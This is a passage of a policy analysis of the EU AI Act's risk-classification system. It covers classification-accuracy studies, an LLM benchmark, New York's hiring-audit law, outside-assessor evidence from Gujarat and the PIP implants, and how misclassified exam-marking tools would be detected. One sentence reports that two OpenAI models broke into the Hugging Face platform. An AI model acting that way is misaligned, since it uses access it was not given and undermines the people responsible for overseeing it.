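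Only six of the 67 clicked to see an expert's contact details, even though the group rated this as the most helpful kind of support. Definitions and examples were much more popular. This is a little worrying because people who are unsure and do not ask for help may guess. Schnitzer and colleagues recommended an official catalogue of classified examples, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, an online guide to its draft guidelines, now provides something close to one. Neither this test nor the accuracy test measured how people perform with those examples.

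### A CV ranker and a body scan

The most recent evidence on agreement comes from *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tested software that reads a system's documentation and works out which of the Act's requirements apply. As part of the test, five AI ethics experts gave their own views on the risk tiers of two real open-source systems.

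All five experts agreed that a tool that ranks CVs is high-risk. The second system marks out structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them. Three experts considered it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited, and one could not tell, so only three of the ten possible pairs of experts agreed.

The list of sensitive uses describes ranking applicants almost exactly, so there was little to interpret for that system. The researchers had picked the scan tool because its classification was open to dispute, so a split was to be expected. The software had classified the scan tool as high-risk because it treated the tool as biometric categorisation. Two of the experts, including one who chose high-risk, objected that the documentation did not support treating it that way.

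The sample was very small (five people and two systems), and none of the five was a lawyer. They also saw the software's output before they answered, which could have influenced them. If so, the unanimous result is less impressive, and it is more notable that two of the five did not follow the software on the scan tool.

The study also suggests that outsiders can learn little from public documents. The software looked for 44 facts that could affect a system's tier. It found six for the CV ranker and five for the scan tool, even though Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had chosen these systems because their files stated the deciding facts. Some of the gaps are harmless, since few companies state that they do not practise social scoring. Even so, a researcher classifying hundreds of tools from their web pages will often have to guess.

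### What company portfolios show

Two German reviews classified AI systems in bulk and estimated how many belong in the high-risk tier. Neither compared its results with the providers' own classifications, so the reviews don't show how often providers choose the wrong tier.

The older one, appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), is now mainly of historical interest because it used drafts of the Act. The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in industry, assessed 106 business uses of AI from a public library. It classified 19 as high-risk (18%), 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. It could not decide about the other 42 (40%), so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

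The uncertainty varied widely between departments. Nine of ten human resources systems were clearly high-risk, and 13 of 14 marketing systems were clearly low-risk. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear, partly because nobody knew whether a company that looks for money laundering does so on behalf of the police. Under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, it does not. Some of the 40% was therefore temporary, because the rules were new and unfinished. Other doubts have lasted longer, such as what counts as a safety component.

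appliedAI expected companies in doubt to choose the high-risk tier to be safe. It also reported that potential customers were already very reluctant to use AI that might turn out to be high-risk. That reluctance gives a provider a commercial reason to do the opposite.

The newer review, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026), covers 628 German AI start-ups. Five language models classified descriptions of the start-ups' products, and two human reviewers checked the results. They could not determine the risk tier of 69 start-ups (11%). Of the other 559, they classified 142 (25%) as high-risk and 147 as having only transparency duties.

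The institute concludes that the high-risk share is well above the 5% to 15% that the European Commission predicted in 2021. But the Commission was estimating the share of AI *applications*, whereas the institute counted *start-ups* and gave each one the tier of its riskiest product. The start-ups had 2,451 use cases between them, or about 3.9 each. If a share *s* of all use cases is high-risk, and they are spread at random, the share of start-ups with at least one is

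1 − (1 − s)^3.9

This equals 25% when *s* is about 7%, well within the Commission's range. A company that sells one hiring tool probably sells others, so high-risk products are not spread at random and the true share is likely higher. But the figure for start-ups does not show that the Commission was wrong.

The reviewers also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, because there was no guidance on it at the time. Some of the 142 start-ups could therefore lawfully stay out of the high-risk tier. If only 100 of them later registered high-risk systems, the gap of 42 could be due to exemptions, changed products, or errors by the reviewers or the start-ups.

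Many of the unclear cases depended on how customers use the product. For example, software that analyses batteries might be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. Software that plans shifts may be low-risk if it relies on the expected number of customers, but high-risk if it takes employees' characteristics into account. Providers usually know which of these applies, so they are less uncertain than outsiders. They do not always know, however, especially if they sell the same product to several industries.

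### Why scores for language models say little

Providers will very probably ask language models to classify their systems, so it is tempting to treat the models' test scores as a forecast. The start-up review seems to offer a good one. The models agreed with the reviewers' final answer for 501 of 559 start-ups, or 90%:

| Reviewers' final tier | Models said high-risk | Models said transparency duties | Models said low-risk |
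|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

Judged against the reviewers' final classifications, the models missed no high-risk start-ups and rated 51 of the 270 low-risk ones (19%) too high. The zeros in the first row are weak evidence, however, because the reviewers started from the models' answers and changed only those they objected to. They could easily have missed a high-risk product that the models had wrongly classified as low-risk with a plausible explanation.

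The reviewers changed 58 of the models' answers, moving 57 to a lower tier. The models may have assigned tiers that were too high, or the reviewers may have been too lenient. The appliedAI Institute for Europe supports start-ups and argued for delaying the high-risk duties, although that does not mean its reviewers were biased. The reviewers could have tested for bias by classifying a sample of start-ups before seeing the models' answers.

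Invented scenarios have a more basic problem, which is that the correct tier can be chosen before the scenario is written. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 339 descriptions of AI systems, each for a tier specified in the prompt, and treated that tier as the correct answer. Another model then had to identify the tier. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine how many of the systems in a tier the model finds with how many of the systems it puts there belong there. The scores were 0.87 for prohibited systems, 0.85 for high-risk ones, 0.65 for limited-risk ones and 0.45 for minimal-risk ones.

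The high scores are unsurprising, because the first model had instructions to make the descriptions fit. One describes a platform that uses hidden audio to influence shoppers "without their conscious awareness", which closely follows the ban's wording. No company would describe its product that way. A real provider of borderline software leaves out the awkward facts, uses the mildest accurate words, or has not yet decided who its customers will be.

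The answers may also be wrong. Davvetas and colleagues based the limited-risk tier partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. They also mention a system that manipulates social media to influence voters, which could be high-risk or prohibited. They acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate their data.

The low score for minimal-risk systems deserves the same scepticism. The second model classified only 29% of them correctly and put the rest in higher tiers. It was a fairly small model in a deliberately simple set-up, and today's best models might score much higher. Even a higher score would only measure how well one model can identify the instructions given to another.

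A provider that wants a low tier could also run several descriptions of its product through a good model and keep the one that the model classifies as exempt. None of these tests covers this use.

### New York's hiring-algorithm law

Employers in New York City can gain from classifying a tool wrongly, unlike anyone in the tests described so far. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use automated tools to assess candidates for jobs or promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these employers must pay for an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish it and tell candidates that they use the tool.

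The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category. If a tool selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 20 / 25, or 0.8. The law does not require an employer to act on a low ratio, but publishing one is embarrassing and could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

An employer can avoid these requirements by deciding that the law does not cover it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered". It also cites Groves and colleagues, who counted only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

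Nineteen sounds very low for a city of New York's size, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many employers used a tool that the law covers. Nineteen would be most of 30 employers but hardly any of 3,000. A missing audit may also have an innocent explanation. The employer may use no such tool, or may have stopped using one because of the law. It may not know that the recruitment software it rents contains a scoring function. Some audits may also have been late or hard to find. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases from an employer that uses a ranking tool every day and has decided that the law does not apply.

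The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection handled complaints and reviewed compliance. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide on a compliance website, the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, while the department had found one.

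At most 17 of the 32 companies (53%) had potential violations, and fewer did if some had more than one. A court might not agree that these were violations. The share also can't be generalized to all of New York's employers unless the auditors picked the companies at random. Only companies that wrongly decided the law didn't apply to them made an error like under-classification, and the totals don't separate them from companies that accepted that it applied but then published an incomplete audit or forgot to notify candidates.

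Comparing the two sets of inspectors is more useful because it suggests how often an authority misses a problem in a company it has already examined. The department apparently found about one problem in 18, or 6%. This rate corresponds to *q* in the earlier break-even calculation, the chance that an examination leads the authority to conclude that the provider broke the rules. When *q* was 1, a 5% chance of examination over three years was enough to deter the large provider. With *q* at 6%, that chance would have to be about 90%, and no amount of inspection would deter the small provider. The true *q* would be higher if some of the 17 potential violations were not real.

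According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Job applicants often did not know that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. The least compliant employers were therefore the hardest to find, as with makers who wrongly treat a medical app as outside the law.

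New York's law puts the duty on the employer, who often bought the tool and may not understand it, whereas the AI Act mostly relies on the company that developed it. Honest ignorance should therefore be less common among providers under the Act. But complying with the Act's high-risk requirements costs more than the yearly audit New York requires, so providers have more reason to avoid that classification.

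Self-reporting can be unreliable even without commercial pressure. The Comptroller also audited New York City's own use of AI, and City & State (2026) reports that one criticism was that the city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its March 2026 report had documented a record number of tools. That could mean that agencies report more completely or that they use more AI, and it does not show how many tools are missing. City agencies have no product to sell and save no certification fee by leaving a tool out, so if their lists are incomplete, lack of time or a vague definition is a more likely cause than profit.

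### How much error needs no motive

People who know the Act seem to make few honest mistakes about systems that plainly match its list of sensitive uses, such as a CV ranker. Across obvious systems in general, a quarter to a third of answers may be wrong when people decide quickly, though a provider that takes its time should make fewer errors. Specialists agree so little on disputed cases that a single error rate is not very meaningful for them.

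People also make honest errors, classifying some systems too strictly and others too leniently. In the accuracy test, several participants with a background in ethics tended to call every system prohibited. The practitioners who imagined misuse were also too strict, while the people who called emotion recognition limited-risk may have been too lenient.

If providers mostly err by classifying their systems too low, incentives will be the obvious explanation. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose how they measure risk so that their system ends up in a lower tier. They argue this on theoretical grounds, without data. The Commission's draft guidelines also give providers less opportunity to do this than they fear, because the exemption does not depend on a risk calculation. However, providers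 can still choose how to describe their products.

Ignorance of the law can also produce a tendency towards low tiers, so such a tendency would not prove that providers respond to incentives. A company that has never heard of the law does nothing, which has the same result as choosing the lowest tier. This is the main difficulty with the New York figures. The tests cannot resolve it because all participants knew there was something to classify.

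The register of exempted systems will allow a better comparison once providers have to use it. Every company in it will have known about the Act, accepted that its system was on the list and looked for an exemption, so simple ignorance cannot explain its mistakes. Researchers could compare the share of exemptions that turn out to be wrong with the share of registered high-risk systems that could have claimed an exemption. If the share of wrong exemptions is much larger, motive is a more likely explanation, although companies that are sure of their exemption are also more likely to claim it.

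Researchers could measure the effect of motive before December 2027. They could give 100 lawyers the same file on a searchable CV database, tell half that they work for the provider and half that they work for the authority, and ask each for the correct tier. Since both groups would apply the same rules to the same file, any difference between their answers, apart from chance, would come from the side they were on.

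## Whether outside assessors do better

The evidence that outside assessment makes products safer is weaker than the testing industry suggests. Outside assessors have no product to sell, which should make them more impartial than providers, but in the best experiment on the subject they often reported what companies wanted when the companies chose and paid them. They became much more honest under different rules for hiring and payment. Even a good assessor usually starts work only after the company has chosen the class, which limits what the assessor can do about under-classification.

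### Self-declared and certified appliances

The most striking comparison comes from IFIA, the trade federation of companies that sell certification. It surveyed small household appliances in the United States and the EU between 2014 and 2016. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, IFIA (2018) reported that 17% of self-declared products had faults that posed a high risk of fire or permanent injury, compared with less than 1% of products that an outside body had certified.

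The federation represented more than 60 testing and certification companies and was using the survey to argue against a text that described self-declaration as cheaper and faster. A more serious problem is that the self-declared products were mostly from Europe and the certified ones mostly from the US, so the gap could partly reflect differences between the two markets. IFIA also gives no sample sizes.

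Companies that seek certification may also differ from those that don't. The UK government's *Third party certification schemes for construction products in the United Kingdom* (2026) lists supply-chain expectations among the reasons for getting a voluntary certificate. A manufacturer that supplies a demanding retail chain probably has better engineers than one that sells through a discount shop, and would make safer toasters even without a certificate.

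This kind of selection could produce the whole gap. Suppose certification has no effect, 1% of the appliances from careful companies are dangerous, and 25% of those from careless companies are. If only careful companies seek certificates, and careless ones make two-thirds of the self-declared appliances, the dangerous share of self-declared appliances is

(1/3 × 1%) + (2/3 × 25%) = 17%

I doubt that selection explains the whole difference, because a certifier that sees a hair dryer catch fire will normally refuse to certify it. But the survey can't show how much of the difference is due to certification.

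The federation later merged into the TIC Council, which ran another survey in 2022. *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), an article by the certification company Nemko, describes its design. Buyers picked products at random from shops in seven EU countries, choosing only those with a CE marking and no sign of outside assessment. A laboratory independent of the TIC Council then tested them against the safety clauses of harmonised standards. Of the 120 products, 85 (71%) failed and 28 (23%) had dangerous faults.

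These figures are better than most market surveillance figures, because the buyers were not following up complaints and the laboratory ignored clauses unrelated to safety. But the products may not have been chosen truly at random. In Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023), the certification company's chief certification officer in Sweden describes buying 20 products in four Stockholm shops. Someone in that job might choose flimsier products without meaning to.

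Intertek's title also overstates the trend. The 15 in the title is a rise in percentage points and covers all faults, while the share of products with dangerous faults rose from 17% to 23%. Two samples of 120 could easily differ by that much by chance. More importantly, the buyers left out certified products. The survey is decent evidence that self-declared appliances are often dangerous, but it can't show whether certified ones are safer.

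A British comparison has a similar weakness. *Combatting Substandard PPE* (2026), from the safety equipment trade body BSIF, reports that 82% of the protective equipment it tested failed, 43% on technical performance. Among products from suppliers on BSIF's register, 96% passed. These figures compare suppliers, not assessment routes, and a company that joins such a register expects checks and is probably more careful to begin with.

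EU law requires a notified body to examine the design of gas appliances, but this requirement has not kept faulty ones off the market. The European Commission (2026) reports that authorities in 13 countries tested 74 gas barbecues, camping cookers and stoves and found performance problems in 31 (42%), most often with safety at high temperatures. Another 23 lacked documents or markings. The authorities may have picked products they suspected, and some makers may have skipped the examination or changed the product afterwards.

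### The PIP breast implants

Europe's best-known failure of outside assessment involved a correctly classified product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, which EU law has placed in class III, the highest risk class, since 2003. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone not approved for medical use. French authorities discovered this in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. Around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

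TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, so PIP could hide the unapproved gel before each visit. TÜV Rheinland did not inspect PIP's business records or have any implants tested.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed her claim. French courts disagreed with each other for years, until a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and was liable to some of the victims.

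The PIP case showed how little an assessor can find if it mostly reads the company's documents and visits when the company expects it. The case doesn't show that self-assessment would have been better, because a company that deceived its assessor would also have signed a false declaration.

The EU responded in 2013 by vetting notified bodies more closely. Experts from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in assessing them, and the Commission recommended unannounced visits. The 2017 medical device regulation made notified bodies apply for designation again. It also requires them to carry out an unannounced audit of each manufacturer they certify at least once every five years, with tests on samples.

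The original AI Act gave notified bodies access to training data and models and let them run their own tests. BSI (2026) objected that the draft amendments removed the references to these powers for AI in regulated products. BSI sells assessments, but its objection is reasonable because an assessor that cannot examine the data has to trust the maker's description of it. That description may be false, as when PIP's paperwork described the approved gel instead of the one it used.

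### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Manufacturers usually choose their notified body and pay its fees, so a strict assessor may lose customers to a more lenient one. The AI Act also generally lets a provider that needs an outside assessor choose any notified body, but a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

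EU law limits this kind of shopping around. A medical device maker can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals. Notified bodies also have reputations to protect and can lose their designation. None of this removes the conflict of interest, and its effect on results is hard to measure without independent checks of the assessors' work.

### Auditors in Gujarat

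An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did that. Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. The plants in the study traditionally chose and paid private audit firms. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

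In Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly left 240 plants under the old system and gave the other 233 a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
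- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. So at least some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

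Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also rechecked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. Those auditors had reported that only 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an important air pollutant. The rechecks found that 59% did. The auditors had also placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant looks legal but not suspiciously clean. The rechecks found only 19% in that band.

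The table shows the results for all pollutants, worked out from the study's regression estimates.

| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | According to rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Random assignment, central payment, rechecks | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms reported higher pollution under the new rules than under the old ones, so better auditors choosing to join the new system can't explain the difference.

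Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This result is less certain than the one on reporting. Water pollution fell but air pollution did not fall significantly, and the average effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

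### Design matters more than a third party's presence

The experiment compared two ways of organising outside assessment, and the difference between them was very large. It did not compare outside assessment with self-assessment, because both groups of plants had outside auditors. A law that requires only that a third party do the assessment could end up with something like the old system.

Duflo and colleagues could not tell which part of the package caused the improvement, because they introduced most of it at once. The bonus started separately, and reported pollution jumped when it did. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but other things could have changed at the same time. If nobody rechecked their work, randomly assigned auditors might take the fee and invent the numbers. Rechecks without random assignment would still leave auditors wanting to please the next client.

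European notified bodies are probably more reliable than Gujarat's old auditors. They tend to be larger, with more to lose from a scandal, and they face closer supervision. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the staff who recheck audits might eventually collude with the auditors. But notified bodies have the same incentive to please the firms that pay them, and I know of no European study that has rechecked their decisions in this way.

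Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the officials can influence the choice. J-PAL, a research network that the researchers belong to, also says the experiment cut air and water pollution by 28%. The journal article does not give that figure, and its result for air pollution alone was not significant.

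In the first year, 30% of the plants under the new system and 26% of those under the old one submitted no audit. Some plants that fail to submit claim that the requirement doesn't cover them, and the researchers suspected that especially dirty plants were avoiding the old system this way. This matters for self-classification because even honest auditors can't report on a plant that doesn't let them in.

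### Queues for assessors

Good assessors are scarce, and stricter vetting can make them scarcer. Europe had around 80 notified bodies for medical devices before the PIP reforms, but fewer than 40 had qualified under the new regulation by late 2022. In October 2022 they reported that they had received 8,120 applications from manufacturers and issued only 1,990 certificates. The number of bodies has since risen to about 50, but Gemmell still described backlogs in 2026.

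This experience contradicts the testing industry's assurances. In 2018, IFIA told the American agency that a well-designed programme was very unlikely to create a bottleneck, because the market had always supplied enough assessors. It also cited an estimate by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, that switching to self-declaration would cost OSHA $360 million a year, because it would have to inspect far more products itself, compared with $1 million for supervising outside certifiers. The estimate leaves out what manufacturers pay the certifiers, so it doesn't show which system is cheaper overall.

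To assess AI, notified bodies need technical staff and a legal mandate. DIGITALEUROPE, whose members would prefer fewer assessments, complained in *Digital simplification package AI* (2025) that the law did not clearly authorise existing bodies to do this work. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) also reports that the TIC Council, which represents testing companies that want more assessments, lobbied against moving more products out of the AI Act's direct regime, warning of a regulatory vacuum lasting five to ten years.

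The number of assessors needed may be manageable. The German start-up review counted 142 companies with a high-risk product. If a full assessment takes 20 working days and an assessor has 200 working days a year, assessing one product from each company would take about 14 assessors a year. Established companies across the EU would add many more products, and updates would need further checks, but finding people who understand both machine learning and the law is probably the harder problem.

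### What an assessor sees too late

An outside assessor usually receives a product only after its maker has put it in a class that requires outside assessment. The assessor can object that the class is wrong, and under EU medical device law a national authority settles any dispute. This helps when a device submitted as class IIa belongs in IIb, but not when a maker has put an app in class I, because the app then doesn't go to an assessor.

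Proposals to extend outside assessment under the AI Act have the same limitation. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* recommends mandatory independent audits. These would probably improve hiring tools whose providers classify them as high-risk, but a provider that calls its ranking tool a filing system would escape both the audit and the other requirements for high-risk systems.

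Mandatory audits could even make under-classification more common, because they would make correct classification more expensive. The Commission's cost study implies that outside audits would add about €68,000 to €105,000 to the initial cost for a company with 100 employees and no quality system. In the earlier example, the small provider gained €500,000 by choosing a lower tier and risked losing €1 million. With the audits added, its break-even chance of being caught would rise from 50% to between 57% and 61%. Authorities would have to inspect more to maintain the same level of deterrence.

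### Checking only the class

A cheaper option is to have an outsider confirm the risk class and leave the rest to the provider. The reviewer would read the sales page and technical description, try the software, and decide which class it belongs in. If this took two days, it would cost about €4,800 at BSI's daily rate, compared with about €48,000 for a 20-day assessment. Six reviewers could check one product from each of the 559 start-ups that the German review could classify, including those that consider themselves low-risk. Assessing the 142 high-risk ones in full would take more than twice as many people.

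An outside check would be most useful when an honest provider is unsure how to classify its product. One developer of a children's drug calculator got an answer by asking a national authority. An outside check would also prevent some over-classification.

Disputed cases would remain difficult for outside assessors. In the accuracy test, lawyers agreed so little on how to classify complicated AI systems that a system's classification could depend on who reviewed it.

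The review would also need Gujarat's rules. An authority should assign reviewers at random, pay them from a common fund and have someone else repeat perhaps a fifth of the reviews. If providers could pick their reviewer, they would look for a lenient one, and the result might be worse than no review, because a provider caught with a high-risk system could produce the certificate as evidence that it had not meant to circumvent the Act's rules. Over many files, the repeat reviews would reveal reviewers who were consistently more lenient than their colleagues, although a second opinion would not measure the truth as a pollution reading roughly does.

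Legislators would still have to decide who must apply for a review. A voluntary review would attract mainly providers who want to comply. A compulsory review for systems that claim the Article 6(3) exemption would cover some of the doubtful cases, but a provider could avoid it by saying that its system was never on the list of high-risk uses, much as the plants in Gujarat said they didn't need an audit.

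## How a wrong AI Act classification would be found and corrected

National authorities have fairly strong powers to correct a wrongly exempted AI system once they know about it. Finding out is harder, because most of the AI Act's warning mechanisms apply only to high-risk systems, so a provider that wrongly claims the exemption avoids them. Systems that providers never register are even harder to find. In June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had named both authorities the Act requires.

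### An exam tool that "prepares" the mark

Suppose a company sells software that reads pupils' exam essays and proposes a mark, which the teacher can accept or change. The European Commission's overview of the Act gives "scoring of exams" as an example of a high-risk use. The company agrees that the use is listed but claims the Article 6(3) exemption, arguing that the software only performs a preparatory task because the teacher decides the mark.

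This is wrong under the Commission's draft guidelines, because a preparatory tool may not evaluate the case, and a proposed mark is an evaluation. The tool arguably profiles pupils too, which would rule out the exemption anyway. But the company doesn't need anyone's approval, so it writes down its reasoning, registers the tool as exempt and starts selling it in February 2028, two months after the high-risk duties begin to apply.

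The register entry gives the provider's contact details, the tool's name, its intended purpose, the exemption condition claimed and whether the tool is still on sale. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council deleted two other items, a short summary of why the provider considers the tool exempt and the list of countries where it is sold. The remaining entry might read "supports teachers in assessing written work; preparatory task". A reader can't tell whether the tool proposes marks or underlines spelling mistakes, and an authority in Portugal can't tell whether any Portuguese school uses it.

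The legislators wanted to cut compliance costs, and they pointed out that authorities can still request the full assessment. But authorities now have less information for deciding whose assessment to request. Entries for exempted police and border systems contain even less. They go into a non-public section of the database and do not state which condition the provider relied on.

### Six ways the mistake could come to light

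| Route | What the authority would see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry | The stated purpose and the exemption condition | What the tool actually does, and where |
| Complaint | One pupil's mark and the circumstances | Pupils who don't know that software proposed their mark |
| Question from a school | How teachers use the tool and how often they change its marks | Schools that prefer not to ask |
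| Incident | A visible failure, such as a whole class marked too low | Small errors spread over many schools |
| Request from a rights body | Differences in marks between groups of pupils | Misclassified tools that show no such differences |
| Competitor's suit | The company's sales material and perhaps a test of the tool | Markets where every seller claims the same exemption |

Anyone who has grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to an authority under Article 85. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not oblige it to investigate each one. The pupil may also lack grounds to suspect an infringement. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, and that explanation could expose the provider's mistake. But because of that mistake, the school will believe that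 the tool is exempt and that it owes no explanation.

The school is best placed to notice that a tool has been wrongly classified. If its teachers accept 98% of the proposed marks unchanged, it is hard to argue that the tool only prepares their work. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must monitor it and report risks to the provider and the authority, but a school with an exempted tool has no such duty. It can ask the company to justify the exemption, but the Act gives only authorities a right to see the file. The school also has a reason not to ask, because it would have extra duties if the tool were classified as high-risk.

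Incident reporting has the same weakness. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The exam company doesn't consider its tool high-risk, so it reports nothing, and the authority may first learn of a marking scandal from a newspaper. Something similar happened in July 2026, after two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

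The July amendments extended the right of equality bodies and other fundamental rights authorities to obtain documents. That right used to cover only high-risk systems on the Act's list, but the new Article 77 drops that limit. An equality body that notices lower marks for pupils with a migrant background could therefore probably obtain the exemption file, though it must now go through the market surveillance authority, which can request the file from the company. The equality body's right to have a system tested still covers only high-risk systems, so the company could object to a test until someone settles the classification.

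A competitor that has paid for compliance could sue, as one did over the German dermatology app. The Act also allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions, although pupils at a state school may not count as consumers. A suit can stop one seller, but it may not help an authority find others that have misclassified their systems.

### Article 80, step by step

Suppose an equality body passes its suspicions to the national authority in September 2028. Article 80, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, then sets out the following procedure:

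1. **Evaluation.** If the authority has "sufficient reason" to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the classification against Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. It does not have to show that the tool has harmed anyone.
2. **Order.** If it finds that the tool is high-risk, it must order the company to meet the high-risk requirements and take any other corrective action, within a period that the authority may set.
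3. **Other countries.** If schools elsewhere use the tool, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states of its findings and its order. The company must correct the tool everywhere in the EU.
4. **Missed deadline.** If the company fails to comply in time, it faces a fine. The authority must also restrict or ban sales in its own country, or withdraw or recall the tool.
5. **Objections.** The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object to these measures. If nobody does, the measures count as justified, and authorities across the EU must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If someone objects, the Commission decides within six months of being notified.

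The evaluation should be fairly easy in this case, because the authority can demand the exemption file and give the tool a few essays to see whether it marks them. Neither step requires training data or source code. The company could resist requests for those while the classification is in dispute, because the Act grants access to them only for high-risk systems, and to source code only as a last resort.

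The company could face the separate fine for misclassifying a system to avoid the high-risk requirements even if it obeys the order promptly, because that fine does not depend on a missed deadline. If the file contains a sincere-sounding argument about preparatory tasks, the authority would probably need other evidence of the company's purpose. Useful evidence would include an early sales page that promised "automatic marking" or an email suggesting the word "preparatory" to avoid the paperwork.

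The Act sets no time limit for most of these steps, so the dates below are assumptions, except for the three months allowed for objections.

| Event | Time limit in the Act | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The tool goes on sale | | February 2028 |
| Pupils receive their first marks | | July 2028 |
| The equality body alerts the authority | None | September 2028 |
| The authority finds that the tool is high-risk | None | December 2028 |
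| The company's time to comply runs out | Set by the authority | June 2029 |
| The authority bans sales in its country | "Without undue delay" for notifying others | July 2029 |
| The period for objections ends | Three months | October 2029 |

In this example, 20 months pass between the first sale and an EU-wide response, and the tool helps mark exams in two summers. The authority could set a much shorter deadline, but building a risk management system and documenting the training data takes months. If the tool threatens pupils' fundamental rights, the authority can instead use Article 79, which allows at most 15 working days for correction.

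Neither procedure requires anyone to mark the old exams again. A pupil who lost a university place would have to rely on the school's appeals process or a court.

The official records may also fail to show that a system was misclassified. When an authority notifies other countries of a ban, it must indicate whether the cause was a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a faulty standard or a breach of the transparency rules. Misclassification is not on this list. An authority could mention it in the description, but a researcher counting the causes could easily miss it, as with the product databases.

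### Tools that appear in no register

The company could also have decided that its tool was not on the Act's list at all. It might describe the software as a study aid that gives pupils feedback on practice essays, even though it knows that teachers use it to mark exams. It would then register nothing and write no exemption file.

This gap matters more than false exemptions, mainly because authorities have no list of the systems in it. Suppose the register contains 300 exempted education tools, 30 of them wrongly exempted, and another 70 high-risk tools are among 5,000 unregistered education products. An authority checking at random would need an average of 10 checks to find a mistake in the register and about 71 to find one outside it. At two days per check, that is 20 working days per mistake in the register and about 143 outside it. The authority would first have to compile the list of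 5,000 unregistered products.

An authority that looked only at the register would report that 10% of exemptions were wrong, without knowing that more than two-thirds of the misclassified tools were missing from the register.

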